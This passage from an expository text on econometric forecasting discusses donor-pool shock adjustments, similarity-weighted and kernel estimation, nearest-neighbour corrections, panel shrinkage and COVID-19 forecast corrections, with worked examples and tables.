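These figures are slightly inconsistent. An adjustment of 4.87 should cut a miss of 9.87 to 5.00, but all three adjusted misses imply an unadjusted miss of about 10.20. With either starting figure, the adjustment removed roughly half of the error.

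No weighted average of these donors could have removed the whole miss, because the largest donor effect was −7.06. Putting all the weight on that donor would still have left a miss of about 3 dollars. Lin and Eck note that the shock was by far the largest ever to the company's share price. A forecaster could also have seen some warning in the similarity weights, since the best match still differed from the target by about 1.5 standard deviations per characteristic.

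#### Checks before the outcome

Lin and Eck propose two checks that a forecaster can run before the target's outcome is known. The first is a bootstrap that creates many artificial versions of each donor series from its residuals and re-estimates the shock effects. It gave the equal-weight adjustment a variance of 0.42, far below the squared mean effect of 23.7.

This version of the bootstrap keeps the same five donors every time, so it leaves out the uncertainty from differences between shocks. The spread of the five estimated effects suggests a variance of about 1.2. That is still far below 23.7, but three of the donors come from the same month and may not be independent.

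The second check, leave-one-out cross-validation, treats each donor in turn as the target and uses the others to adjust its forecast. A simple version needs only the five effects in the table. Without an adjustment, the root-mean-square error is 5.3 dollars. Adjusting each forecast by the average of the other four effects lowers it to 2.7 dollars. The adjustment reduces the error in four of the five cases, but for Bear Stearns it raises the error from 0.9 dollars to 4.9.

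The spread of the donors' effects also shows how uncertain the adjusted forecast was. If the five effects were independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95 percent range for the next one would run from −12.3 to +2.6 dollars. Monday's fall was within this range, so it was not clear evidence that the donors were unsuitable. But with only five donors, the range is so wide that it includes a small rise.

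#### Adding supply and demand effects

Lin and Eck then considered whether ConocoPhillips had experienced two shocks at once. They put the 2014 episode in a supply pool and the four from 2008 in a demand pool, estimated an effect from each pool, and added the two effects.

| Weights | Miss with one pool, dollars | Miss with two pools, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Inverse-variance | 5.81 | 1.46 |
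| Similarity | 5.39 | 0.41 |

The improvement is large, but it comes mainly from nearly doubling the adjustment. With equal weights, the supply effect is −4.21 and the demand effect is −5.04, so the total is −9.25 instead of −4.87. Almost any method that produced a larger adjustment would have improved this forecast, because the one-pool adjustment was much too small.

There was a reasonable case for adding two effects, since forecasters knew about both the price war and the pandemic on Sunday night. But the supply effect is estimated from a single donor, and the demand pool consists of financial crises, which may be a poor guide to a pandemic. Adding the effects also assumes that neither shock changed the impact of the other. If the combined effect had been only −5 dollars, the one-pool adjustment would have been almost exactly right and the two-pool adjustment would have overshot by more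 than 4 dollars. One outcome is not enough to tell which approach would work better next time.

Wang and Eck reran the case with slightly different models and got similar results. The miss fell from $10.66 to $5.68 with equal weights, $5.04 with similarity weights, and $0.89 with two pools. Multiplying both pool effects by 0.9 reduced the miss to $0.26. They present the 0.9 as a sensitivity setting rather than an estimate.

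### When shock effects vary widely

Lin and Eck used simulations to show how the method gets worse as shock effects become less predictable. The effects depended partly on 25 observed characteristics, and Lin and Eck varied the size of the unexplained part. The average effect was about 52, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The following results are for ten donors.

| Standard deviation of unexplained effects | Average miss, no adjustment | Average miss, equal weights | Average miss, similarity weights | Correct decisions, equal weights |
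|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 20 | 19 | 91% |
| 25 | 51 | 27 | 27 | 74% |
| 50 | 58 | 41 | 47 | 57% |
| 100 | 79 | 72 | 89 | 51% |

The last column shows how often the bootstrap was right about whether to adjust, as estimated by leave-one-out checks. When the effects varied most, it did no better than random guessing, and the adjustment's benefit had largely disappeared. Each row covers only 30 simulated data sets, so the differences in the last row could easily be due to chance.

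Similarity weights are riskier in such cases because they often rely on a few donors. If unexplained effects have a standard deviation of 100, splitting nearly all the weight equally between two donors gives the adjustment a variance of about 5,000, which exceeds the squared mean effect of about 2,700. Equal weights on ten donors would give a variance of about 1,000. The bootstrap also selected the similarity adjustment too often. In the last row, it selected the adjustment in 93 percent of the data sets, but only about half of the resulting decisions were correct.

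Ordinary noise can also make the adjusted forecast worse than the unadjusted one. When the researchers raised the noise's standard deviation to 100 and set that of the unexplained effects to 5, forecasts missed by an average of 130 without an adjustment, 135 with equal weights and 141 with similarity weights.

With more donors, the decision whether to adjust was more reliable, but Lin and Eck found no evidence that the forecasts were more accurate. The variance formula suggests that any gain in accuracy was too small to detect with 30 data sets. If differences between shocks are the main source of error, the MSFE with equal weights is proportional to $1+1/n$, so going from 5 to 25 donors lowers the typical forecast error by only about 7 percent.

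These simulations favour the method in one respect, because the target's shock always follows the same rules as the donors' shocks. In separate simulations where the effects didn't depend on the characteristics, equal and inverse-variance weights often did better than similarity weights.

### Volatility after the 2016 election

News can make a price more volatile even if nobody can tell which way it will move. Lundquist and Eck therefore adapted the method to forecast the variance of returns. Their baseline is a GARCH model, which updates the variance each day:

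$$\sigma_t^2=\omega+a\,r_{t-1}^2+b\,\sigma_{t-1}^2.$$

Here $r_{t-1}$ is the previous day's return minus its mean. The model raises its forecast only after a large return, so the forecast cannot reflect overnight news. Lundquist and Eck add a shock term to each donor's variance equation and estimate it. They then average the estimates with similarity weights and add the result to the target's GARCH forecast.

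They applied this method to the US presidential election of November 8, 2016, whose result became known only after the stock market had closed. They forecast the next day's variance of IYG, a fund that holds shares in American financial companies, using the elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012 as donors.

The similarity weights were almost equal for 2004 and 2012 and close to zero for 2008, when markets were in crisis. The adjusted forecast came reasonably close to the variance calculated from that day's five-minute returns, while the unadjusted forecast was far too low. Equal weights did worse because they gave a third of the weight to 2008, which had a large estimated effect.

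#### Fifty versions of the forecast

Lundquist and Eck then repeated the forecast with the Brexit referendum as a fourth donor, leaving out one donor, one characteristic, both or neither. This gave 50 forecasts. They scored each with the quasi-likelihood loss,

$$\frac{R}{F}-\ln\frac{R}{F}-1,$$

where $R$ is the measured variance and $F$ the forecast. The loss is zero for a perfect forecast, 0.19 for one twice as high as the outcome and 0.31 for one half as high.

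The unadjusted forecast was about one fifth of the outcome, a loss of 2.35. One adjusted forecast had the same loss because nearly all its weight fell on 2004, when the estimated effect was close to zero. The other 49 adjusted forecasts had losses of 0.21 or less. The median of all 50 adjusted forecasts had a loss of 0.005, an error of about 10 percent.

The results were much more sensitive to the date of the Brexit shock. The first forecasts used its effect on June 23, 2016, the day of the vote. When Lundquist and Eck used June 24 instead, the forecast with every donor and characteristic was about 2.4 times the outcome, which raised its loss from 0.014 to 0.29. This forecast was still much better than the unadjusted one.

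June 24 seems the better parallel to the US election, because trading in New York on June 23 ended before the British polls closed. Lundquist and Eck left Brexit out of their main forecast because they were unsure when the news had reached the market. In November 2016, a forecaster would have had to choose a date without knowing which would give the better result.

This sensitivity is unsurprising when the shock lasts one day, because the estimated effect is then roughly that day's squared return minus the variance the model would have predicted without the shock. If returns are normally distributed, a squared return has a standard deviation about 1.4 times the variance it estimates. Lundquist and Eck prove that the estimated effect approaches the true one as the series grows longer, but this helps little here because more years of data improve the baseline model without adding another observation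 of the shock.

#### Different donor pools

Wang and Eck analyzed the same day again, using three sets of donors and fewer characteristics. They measured the outcome by the squared daily return. In thousandths, the actual value was 1.750 and the unadjusted forecast was 0.068.

| Donors | Similarity weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 US election and two Brexit episodes | 1.516 | 1.310 |
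| US elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012 | 0.233 | 0.516 |
| All three US elections and three Brexit episodes | 0.778 | 0.897 |

Every adjusted forecast was closer to the outcome than the unadjusted one. But with similarity weights, the choice of donors changed the forecast by a factor of more than six. Equal weights gave closer forecasts in two of the three cases.

The unadjusted forecast implies a standard deviation of 0.8 percent for daily moves, and the three similarity forecasts imply 3.9, 1.5 and 2.8 percent. The fund moved by 4.2 percent, which would be very unusual if the standard deviation were 0.8 percent, but not if it were 2.8 or 3.9 percent. The move is strong evidence that volatility had risen, but it is not enough to determine which of the higher forecasts was best.

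The second row uses the same elections as Lundquist and Eck's main forecast, which came close to the actual outcome. The two results are not directly comparable because the studies used different characteristics and measured the outcome differently. The five-minute returns excluded the overnight move and the first five minutes of trading, when much of the reaction may have occurred.

### Apple and the limits of single cases

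The published version of Lin and Eck's article added Apple as a second share-price example. Wang and Eck adapted this example to forecast Apple's closing price on November 11, 2020, the day after the company announced new MacBooks. They used three donors from 2017 to 2019 and included a term for an event in October 2020 to keep that event from distorting the baseline.

The baseline forecast was 116.05 dollars and the actual price was 119.49. Adjusting the forecast with similarity weights reduced the error from 3.44 dollars to 2.36, and equal weights reduced it to 2.56, so both closed less than a third of the gap. Wang and Eck also found that an adjustment that improves one baseline forecast may not improve another.

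The ConocoPhillips, election and Apple examples each provide one outcome. The researchers also chose the donors and models after these outcomes were known, so they could have favoured choices that worked, even without intending to. Wang and Eck describe their applications as retrospective illustrations that don't show a general gain in accuracy. They also caution in the package manual, *Donor-Adjusted Post-Shock Forecasting* (2026), that the Apple data do not reproduce the data available at the time.

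A stronger test would fix the rules for choosing donors and weights in advance, then apply them to many shocks, including those that turned out to have little effect. Wang and Eck recommend forecasting repeatedly from successive dates where possible. They also warn that two shocks can match closely on measured characteristics and still work differently.

### Forecasts beyond the first period

Lin and Eck's condition applies only to the first post-shock period. The postshock package also produces forecasts for later periods, but it adds the same adjustment to each. This is right if the shock immediately moves the series to a new level and keeps it there. But after the one-period shock of 8 in the earlier autoregression, a constant adjustment of 8 would be too large by 4 in the second period and by 6 in the third.

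A constant adjustment also fits volatility poorly after a brief shock. In a GARCH model, the extra variance is multiplied by $a+b$ each day once the shock is over. In Lundquist and Eck's simulations, $a+b$ is 0.92, so about half of the extra variance remains after eight days. Lundquist and Eck suggest using the lengths of the donors' shocks to decide how long to keep adjusting, but leave this for later research.

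Adding a constant to a forecast cannot fully correct for a change in a slope, but Lundquist and Eck suggest that similar past cases could also help estimate a model's other coefficients. *Forecast adjustment under shocks* (Lundquist, 2025) develops this idea into a general framework called Similarity-based Parameter Correction.

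## Estimating new coefficients from similar periods and related series

If a shock changes a slope, a donor's shock effect may be the wrong size for the target. Suppose a crisis raises a slope from 0.2 to 0.8. The shock effect is 0.6 for a donor whose predictor was 1, but 2.4 for a target whose predictor is 4. The forecaster would do better to borrow the new slope, either from similar periods in the target's own past or from related series that have already been through the change.

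### Weighting past periods by similarity

Marcellino, Kapetanios and Dendramis (2020), in *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting*, estimate all of a model's coefficients from past periods that resemble the present. They measure resemblance with a trigger variable $z$, such as the oil price. With one predictor, the method picks the intercept and slope that minimise

$$\sum_t k_t\,(y_{t+1}-a-b\,x_t)^2, \qquad k_t=K\!\left(\frac{z_T-z_t}{H}\right).$$

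The function $K$, called a kernel, gives the most weight to periods in which the trigger was close to its current value $z_T$. They use a normal kernel, $K(u)=e^{-u^2/2}$ apart from a constant that cancels out. The bandwidth $H$ determines how quickly the weights fall as the trigger values move apart. If $\mathbf{x}_t$ is a column containing a 1 and all the predictors, the estimated coefficients are

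$$\hat\beta_T=\Big(\sum_t k_t\,\mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{x}_t'\Big)^{-1}\sum_t k_t\,\mathbf{x}_t\,y_{t+1}.$$

Several familiar methods are special cases of this formula. A very wide bandwidth makes all the weights nearly equal, which gives ordinary least squares. If the trigger is the calendar date, the weights depend only on each observation's age, so the method discounts old data. A kernel that is one up to some age and zero beyond it then gives a rolling window.

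Weighting observations by a trigger instead of by age can give a crisis thirty years ago more weight than last month. This helps only if the coefficients still depend on the trigger in the same way. The standard theory behind the estimator assumes that the coefficients are a smooth, fixed function of the trigger and that the data are stationary.

The formula above uses the trigger's value when the predictor was known, while the one that Marcellino and colleagues print uses its value when the outcome arrived. The difference is small if the trigger moves slowly. But if the trigger is the target itself, their formula gives more weight to past outcomes close to the latest one, which moves the forecast towards no change.

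#### A crisis with a precedent

Suppose a record contains 80 calm periods with a slope of 0.2 and a trigger of 0, and 20 crisis periods with a slope of 0.8 and a trigger of 3. The predictor averages zero and has the same variance throughout, and the bandwidth is 1. If the trigger is 3 today, each crisis period has a weight of 1 and each calm period a weight of $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011. Leaving out noise, the estimated slope is

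$$\frac{80(0.011)(0.2)+20(1)(0.8)}{80(0.011)+20(1)}\approx0.77.$$

Ordinary least squares on the full sample would give 0.32.

| Trigger today | Estimated slope | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 80.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 20.9 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.2 |

In the last row, the method returns 0.8 with no warning, even though the trigger has never been near 6. Trigger values in the crisis periods are far from 6, but those in the calm periods are even further away, so the crisis periods get almost all the weight. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem. With predictor and noise variances of 1, it is about 0.22 at a trigger of 6 and 0.21 at a trigger of 3, because both estimates rely on the same 20 periods. A forecaster can detect this problem by checking the sum of the weights before the formula divides by it.

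In this example, the estimate is always an average of the two past slopes, so it cannot exceed 0.8. If the true slope rises linearly with the trigger, it is 1.4 at a trigger of 6. The forecaster could extend the line, but has no past data to check whether it continues.

Even when there is a precedent, using fewer data can make forecasts less accurate. With the same variances, the MSFE in a crisis is about 1.05 with the kernel estimate and 1.24 with the full-sample estimate. If the crisis slope had been only 0.3, the full-sample estimate would have been better, with an MSFE of 1.02 against 1.05. The two slopes have to differ by about 0.24 before the kernel estimate gives the lower MSFE.

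#### Choosing the bandwidth

Marcellino and colleagues choose the bandwidth by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that would have forecast best. Their end-of-sample scheme judges each value by the MSFE of the last 6 or 12 one-step forecasts. Their clustered scheme uses forecasts from similar times instead:

1. Compare the latest one or two values of the trigger with the values at each earlier date, and add up the squared differences.
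2. Rank the earlier dates from most to least similar.
3. Choose the bandwidth with the lowest MSFE over the 6 or 12 most similar dates.

The clustered scheme makes more sense at the start of a crisis, when the latest forecasts all come from calm months. In the example, using a bandwidth of 1 instead of a very wide one lowers the MSFE by 0.19 in a crisis but by only 0.01 in calm periods, so forecasts from calm months are little help in choosing the bandwidth. Even with twelve crisis forecasts, though, the estimated difference in MSFE between the two bandwidths would have a standard error of nearly 0.3, which is larger than the 0.19 gain.

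### Tests of the kernel method

Marcellino and colleagues first tried the method on simulated series of 1,000 observations, forecasting the last 240. In one set, each value depended on the past values most similar to the latest one. In the other, a first-order autoregression switched between two regimes depending on the series' own recent growth. The table gives the MSFE relative to a first-order autoregression with fixed coefficients, averaged over 300 series.

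| Method | Similarity process | Two-regime process |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model of the correct type | 0.89–0.94 | 0.82 |
| Kernel with a trigger variable | 0.93–0.95 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Kernel with time as the trigger | 0.98–1.00 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Drifting coefficients | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| ARMA(1,1), fixed coefficients | 0.95 | 0.92 |

An ARMA(1,1) model adds the previous period's error to a first-order autoregression. In both sets, the trigger gave better forecasts than discounting by age. However, both processes return to earlier conditions, which the method requires.

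#### Fourteen US series

The main test used 14 monthly US series, including employment, industrial production, prices, interest rates and money. Marcellino and colleagues made about 440 one-month-ahead forecasts for each series between 1980 and 2017. They tried six triggers: the target itself, its quarterly change, its yearly change, oil prices, housing starts and the federal funds rate.

They write that a similarity method had the lowest MSFE for 10 of the 14 series, but then list 11. Their results support 11, with eight outright wins and three ties to two decimal places. The best method's forecasts differed significantly from the autoregression's for only five series.

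The number of wins is weak evidence for the similarity approach because the comparison included up to 41 versions of it for each series and only 11 other methods, including the autoregression. If all 52 were equally good and their errors were independent, a similarity version would come first for about 11 of the 14 series. This is only a rough benchmark because the methods' errors are closely related.

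A fairer test uses one version throughout. Marcellino and colleagues recommend a smoothed form of the target as the trigger, with clustered cross-validation. One such version, which uses the quarterly change and the 12 most similar dates, beat the first-order autoregression for 12 of the 13 series with results, with an MSFE about 7 percent lower on average. But it beat an autoregression with more lags for only about half of the series, and an ARMA(1,1) with fixed coefficients had an average MSFE about 12 percent lower than the first-order autoregression. Most of the improvement over the first-order autoregression therefore did not require changing coefficients.

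Combining the two ideas sometimes helped. An ARMA(1,1) with trigger-based coefficients beat one with fixed coefficients for 10 of the 14 series, again after a search over many versions. But with housing starts as the trigger, one version's forecasts of the money stock had an MSFE nine times that of the autoregression, and about 21 times in recessions.

#### Results in recessions

The gains were larger in recessions, mainly for employment, unemployment and industrial production. The next table gives MSFEs relative to the first-order autoregression. The similarity column shows whichever version did best in each period, so the comparison favors that method.

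| Series and period | Best similarity version | Drifting coefficients | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment, all months | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| Payroll employment, recessions | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Unemployment, all months | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.75 |
| Unemployment, recessions | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Industrial production, all months | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.56 |
| Industrial production, recessions | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

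For payroll employment, assuming that last month's growth would continue did almost as well in recessions as the best similarity version. For the other two series, a model with drifting coefficients did better than every similarity version. The large gains over the autoregression may therefore show only that the autoregression predicted a return to normal growth too soon, and they are not evidence that past recessions contained useful information.

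In recessions, a similarity method again ranked first for 11 of the 14 series, but the difference from the autoregression was significant for only one. Few forecasts cover recessions, and the months within a recession are not independent.

### Nearest-neighbour forecasts

A nearest-neighbour forecast looks for the past stretches of data most like the latest one and uses what happened next. Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong (2017), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in Times of Crises*, combine this idea with an ARMA model. Their method corrects the forecast by an added amount instead of re-estimating the coefficients:

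1. Take the latest $k$ observations as a block.
2. Compare it with every earlier block of the same length, giving recent observations within each block more weight.
3. Pick the $m$ closest blocks and find the ARMA model's forecast error just after each one.
4. Add the average of these errors to the current ARMA forecast.

If the model forecasts a fall of 0.5 percent and its errors after the three closest blocks were −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 points, the corrected forecast is a fall of 0.7 percent. The researchers choose $k$ and $m$ by how well each combination has forecast in the past.

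They compare blocks either by their levels or by their deviations from the block's own average. A fall from 5 to 4 to 3 and a fall from 3 to 2 to 1 have the same deviations but different levels. Matching on deviations can therefore find a similar decline that began at a different level.

Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong tested the method on 13 monthly US series, forecasting one month ahead from 1990 to 2015. Matching on levels beat the linear model for 10 series, and matching on deviations beat it for all 13. Each version was significantly better than the linear model at the 5 percent level for four series, and neither was significantly worse for any. The Markov-switching model they tried was less consistent and did worse than the linear model for six series.

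Much of the improvement came in the 2007–09 recession, when the method found matches mainly in the 1980 recession, with some in 1975. Its forecasts of payroll employment were still too optimistic, but less so than the linear model's. It did not improve forecasts of hourly earnings, which had behaved differently in each earlier recession.

The method relies on few precedents. In *Macroeconomic forecasting in times of crisis*, a discussion of this work, Zimic (2017) points out that the economy is in recession only about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, thirty years of monthly data contain about 36 recession months, from only a few recessions.

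Adding house prices to the matching improved the forecasts further, making them significantly better than the linear model's for eight of the 13 series at the 10 percent level. But the researchers chose house prices after a recession that began with a housing crash. A forecaster in 2006 would have had less reason to prefer house prices to oil or stock prices.

The journal version, *Macroeconomic forecasting in times of crises* (Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong, 2023), repeats the exercise in real time for 1999 to 2015. It again reports that the method forecasts better than linear, nonlinear and time-varying models, especially in the 2007–09 recession. The real-time design removes the advantage of revised data, but most of the evidence still comes from the same recession.

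#### An earlier negative result

Similarity methods had a poor reputation before this work. In 1990, Francis Diebold and James Nason used locally weighted regression, which is closely related to the kernel method, to forecast the exchange rates of ten currencies against the dollar after 1973. They found no improvement in out-of-sample forecasts.

Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong argue that earlier studies used short samples with few sudden movements to learn from. They also say that the method needs persistent series with recurring patterns. This requirement could explain the exchange-rate result, since changes in exchange rates have little persistence, and it fits their own failure with hourly earnings. So forecasting employment well is no reason to expect the method to forecast asset prices well.

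### Triggers that move before the outcome

Neither set of tests directly measures whether these methods help when there are no post-break observations. In the brand-crisis example, the sales figures end in the good months before the crisis, so a trigger based on past sales or a nearest-neighbour search would still match the present with other good months. The trigger that Marcellino and colleagues recommend has this limitation because it is a smoothed form of the target.

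An outside trigger can react in time if the forecaster observes it between the shock and the next outcome. Outside triggers did less well in the tests on 14 series. Over the whole period, one gave the lowest MSFE of any similarity version for only three series (the three-month interest rate, unemployment and capacity utilisation) and tied for the lowest on industrial production.

Housing starts were the most useful outside trigger in recessions, cutting the MSFE for payroll employment and unemployment to roughly half that of the autoregression. But these averages cover every month of each recession, and in most of those months the target had already begun to fall, so they don't measure accuracy in the first month after the break. Housing starts also give no signal of a recession that begins elsewhere, as in 2001, when homebuilding held up.

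A stricter test would use only forecasts made after a known shock but before the first outcome that follows it, with a trigger chosen in advance. Any one series has few such cases, which is one reason to look at other series.

### Borrowing coefficients across units

A panel is a data set that follows many units, such as countries, firms or shops, over time. If some units have already been through a break, forecasters can use their data from after the break to estimate the new coefficients. The simplest approach is to pool the units by fitting one regression to all of them, which assumes they share the same coefficients. Estimating each unit separately avoids this assumption but gives noisy estimates for units with few observations.

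Shrinkage is a compromise. Suppose the true slopes vary across units around a mean $\bar b$ with variance $\tau^2$, and unit $i$'s own estimate $\hat b_i$ has sampling variance $s_i^2$. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate is

$$\tilde b_i=\bar b+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}\,(\hat b_i-\bar b).$$

The approach is called empirical Bayes because the forecaster estimates $\bar b$ and $\tau^2$ from the panel instead of assuming them. A unit with no post-break data has an infinite $s_i^2$, so its estimate is the mean of the other units' new slopes.

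In the earlier example, wage growth responded to inflation with a slope of 0.8 before the country's central bank adopted a tougher policy. Suppose nine other countries have already made the same change, and their estimated new slopes average 0.3. These estimates have a variance of 0.05 across countries. Sampling error accounts for 0.04 of that, so the true slopes have a variance of about 0.01.

With inflation 4 points above normal, the correction to the wage forecast is again −2 points, but it is now based on how workers elsewhere reacted to such a policy, not on theory. The error variance of the borrowed slope is $0.01+0.05/9$, or about 0.016, which gives the correction a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the country's own data later give a slope of 0.6 with a sampling variance of 0.04, the shrinkage estimate is 0.36.

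The forecaster could borrow the change in the slope instead of its new level. If the nine slopes had averaged 0.5 before the policy, they fell by 0.2 on average, which suggests a new slope of 0.6 for this country instead of 0.3. The forecaster cannot use this country's own data to choose between the two before the next outcome, but the other countries' data can help. Borrowing the change makes more sense if the countries with high slopes before the policy also had high slopes afterwards.

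In *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models* (2020), Laura Liu, Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide developed an empirical-Bayes method for panels of many short series. It relies on Tweedie's formula,

$$\tilde b_i=\hat b_i+s_i^2\,\frac{d\ln p(\hat b_i)}{d\hat b_i},$$

where $p$ is the density of the estimates across units that have the same sampling variance. The formula moves each estimate towards values that are more common in the panel. If $p$ is normal, it gives the same answer as the shrinkage formula above, but the forecaster can also estimate $p$ from the data without assuming a shape. They applied the method to the revenues of US bank holding companies.

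The method suits units with only a few observations after a break, but it needs other units whose post-break coefficients are relevant. If the break affects every unit at the same time, all the available estimates describe the old process, and shrinking them towards each other only estimates the old coefficients more precisely.

#### Breaks that hit every unit together

Panels help forecasters detect a common break quickly once outcomes arrive. Jushan Bai showed in 2010 that, with enough series, a forecaster can date a common break accurately even with only one observation of each series after it.

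Suppose 100 series with independent noise all shift up by half a noise standard deviation. The average of their first post-break errors is 0.5 noise standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.1, so the shift is obvious after one period. A single series needed about 32 observations in the earlier calculation.

This result requires the noise to be independent across series. If the noise in any two series has a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is about 0.46 instead of 0.1, and a shift of 0.5 is no longer clear. Adding more series hardly helps, because they all share the common noise. A temporary shock that hits every unit also looks like a common break in the first period.

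### A general framework for corrections

Like the donor method, the methods in this section use similar cases to adjust a forecast. Lundquist and Eck set out the choices to make: whether to use the target's own data or outside data, which parameter to correct, and how to turn the data into a correction, including what weights to use.

| Method | Source of evidence | What changes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
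| Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong | Target's own past | An added amount | Equal, for the closest blocks |
| Marcellino and colleagues | Target's own past | Every coefficient | Closeness of the trigger |
| Lin and Eck | Past shocks to the same or other series | An added amount | Equal, by precision or by similarity |
| Lundquist and Eck | Past shocks to the same or other series | Intercept of the variance equation | Similarity |
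| Panel shrinkage | Other units | Any coefficient | Precision |

Lundquist applies Similarity-based Parameter Correction to several time-series models and gives formal results for some of them. The dissertation also considers when a forecaster should abandon the default model instead of correcting it.

One way to extend the donor method to a whole vector of coefficients is to average how much each donor's coefficients changed:

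$$\tilde\beta_1=\hat\beta_1+\sum_i w_i\,\big(\hat\beta_i^{\text{after}}-\hat\beta_i^{\text{before}}\big).$$

Suppose the target has an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.5. One donor's intercept fell by 0.4 and its slope rose by 0.3, while another's intercept stayed the same and its slope rose by 0.1. Averaging these changes with similarity weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives the target a new intercept of 0.7 and a new slope of 0.75. The forecast rises by 0.7 when the predictor is 4 but falls by 0.3 when it is zero, so adding the same amount to every forecast could not reproduce the change.

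However, correcting a slope requires more data from each donor. One post-shock outcome is enough to estimate an added amount, but not to separate a change in the intercept from a change in the slope. If each donor has ten post-shock observations, and the predictor and noise both have a variance of 1, each new slope has a standard error of about 0.32. The weighted average of the donors' slope changes then has a standard error of 0.25, even if the old slopes are known exactly and the true changes are identical.

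That standard error equals the slope correction. As noted earlier, an unbiased correction lowers the MSFE by $d^2-s^2$, so applying the full slope correction would bring no gain on average. With 40 post-shock observations per donor, the standard error would fall to about 0.13 and the correction would be worth making.

A longer post-shock window isn't always better, though. Lundquist and Eck advise forecasters to err on the side of assuming that a donor's shock was short, because including periods after the shock has ended makes its estimated effect too small. The best donors for estimating a new slope are therefore those whose coefficients changed long ago and have not reverted.

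## The pandemic as a test of post-shock adjustments

In spring 2020, forecasters knew that a huge shock had hit the economy before they had official figures on its effect, and their information changed quickly. Several adjusted their models and published the results, so the pandemic is the best-documented test of forecasting with almost no post-break data.

| Date in 2020 | What US forecasters knew | What they did not know |
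|---|---|---|
| Late March | Businesses were closing and market prices had reacted | Any monthly figure for output or jobs after the closures |
| Late April | In March, industrial production had fallen by 5.5 percent and employment by 0.5 percent | First-quarter GDP |
| June | GDP had fallen at an annualised rate of 4.8 percent in the first quarter; in April, unemployment was 14.7 percent and consumption almost 20 percent below its February peak | Second-quarter GDP and the speed of the recovery |

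An annualised rate is the growth over a full year if every quarter grew at the current quarter's rate. A forecaster in late April had no GDP figure from after the break, and a forecaster in June had only one, for a quarter that was mostly over before the closures began.

### Carrying over the errors of 2008–09

Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, took the position of a forecaster at the end of April. They used eleven models that relate quarterly GDP growth to one monthly indicator, and ran them with six indicators. Each model produced a nowcast (an estimate for a period that has just ended or is still under way) and forecasts up to the end of 2022.

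They then tried two adjustments that draw on the financial crisis:

- The intercept correction adds the errors that the same model would have made in the financial crisis. The error for the third quarter of 2008 goes into the nowcast for the first quarter of 2020, the next quarter's error into the next forecast, and so on.
- Similarity estimation keeps the model but estimates its coefficients only on data from around the financial crisis. It is a simple form of the kernel method, with weights of one and zero.

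The intercept correction amounts to Lin and Eck's method with a single donor and a separate effect for each horizon. It assumes that a model's forecast errors will be the same at the same stage of both crises. Foroni and colleagues acknowledge that the causes differed, but argue that both crises sharply raised uncertainty and that no other event in recent decades came as close to the pandemic in size.

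The forecaster also has to decide which stages of the two crises match. The US recession officially began in December 2007, but Foroni and colleagues started from the third quarter of 2008 because industrial production fell by 4.4 percent that September, much as it did in March 2020.

The table shows the average nowcast for the first quarter of 2020 with each indicator. The first official figure was −4.8 percent. For these nowcasts, the similarity method used only data from 2008 to the third quarter of 2011.

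| Indicator | No adjustment | Intercept correction | Similarity estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | −1.3 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
| Employment | 2.0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Corporate credit spread | −0.4 | −2.9 | 1.2 |
| Expected stock volatility (VIX) | −0.3 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Survey of purchasing managers | 2.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Financial conditions index | 3.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Average miss, points | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

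The intercept correction improved the nowcasts from five of the six indicators. It worsened the nowcast from industrial production because several models using that indicator had been too pessimistic about the third quarter of 2008. Models using the VIX had missed that downturn entirely, so they received a large negative correction, which happened to be almost exactly right in 2020.

The good similarity result for industrial production may be luck, because the short window contains 15 quarters and the most flexible models have at least 12 coefficients.

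Foroni and colleagues did not test the adjustments in real time. They dated their first version June 6, more than five weeks after the GDP release, so they could see which adjustment worked for the first quarter. They also had no earlier crisis on which to check the corrections.

The correction also made the forecasts more alike. A single common pattern explained 65 percent of the variation in forecasts across models and indicators before the correction, and more than 94 percent after it. Foroni and colleagues infer that the models disagreed in similar ways in both crises. But adding errors with a similar shape to every forecast can by itself make the forecasts agree, even if that shape is wrong for the new crisis.

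#### The collapse and the recovery

In a November 2020 version of their paper, Foroni and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecasts of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose panel had answered before the closures. They called the correction successful after comparing the corrected first-quarter forecast with the outcome. The next table adds the later outcomes, using early official figures. *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent* (Ho, 2021) puts the second-quarter fall in GDP at 9 percent, or about 31 percent annualised.

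| Quarter of 2020 | Panel's forecast | Corrected forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | −1.7 | −4.8 |
| Second | 2.1 | −7.4 | About −31 |
| Third | 2.0 | −4.1 | About 33 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | −0.6 | About 4 |

In the second quarter, the correction had the right sign but was less than a third of the size needed. As in the ConocoPhillips case, the past shock was much smaller than the new one. In the third quarter, the correction had the wrong sign, because the economy was still shrinking at the matching stage of the financial crisis. Over all four quarters, the correction lowered the MSFE by only about 7 percent.

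The correction did much better for the level of GDP at the end of the year. The corrected forecasts imply a fall of about 3.5 percent over 2020 and the original ones a rise of 2 percent, while GDP actually fell by about 2.5 percent. The corrected forecasts came close because two huge errors of opposite sign nearly cancelled out. The correction would therefore have helped a forecaster working on annual budgets, but would have done very little for one interested in quarterly growth.

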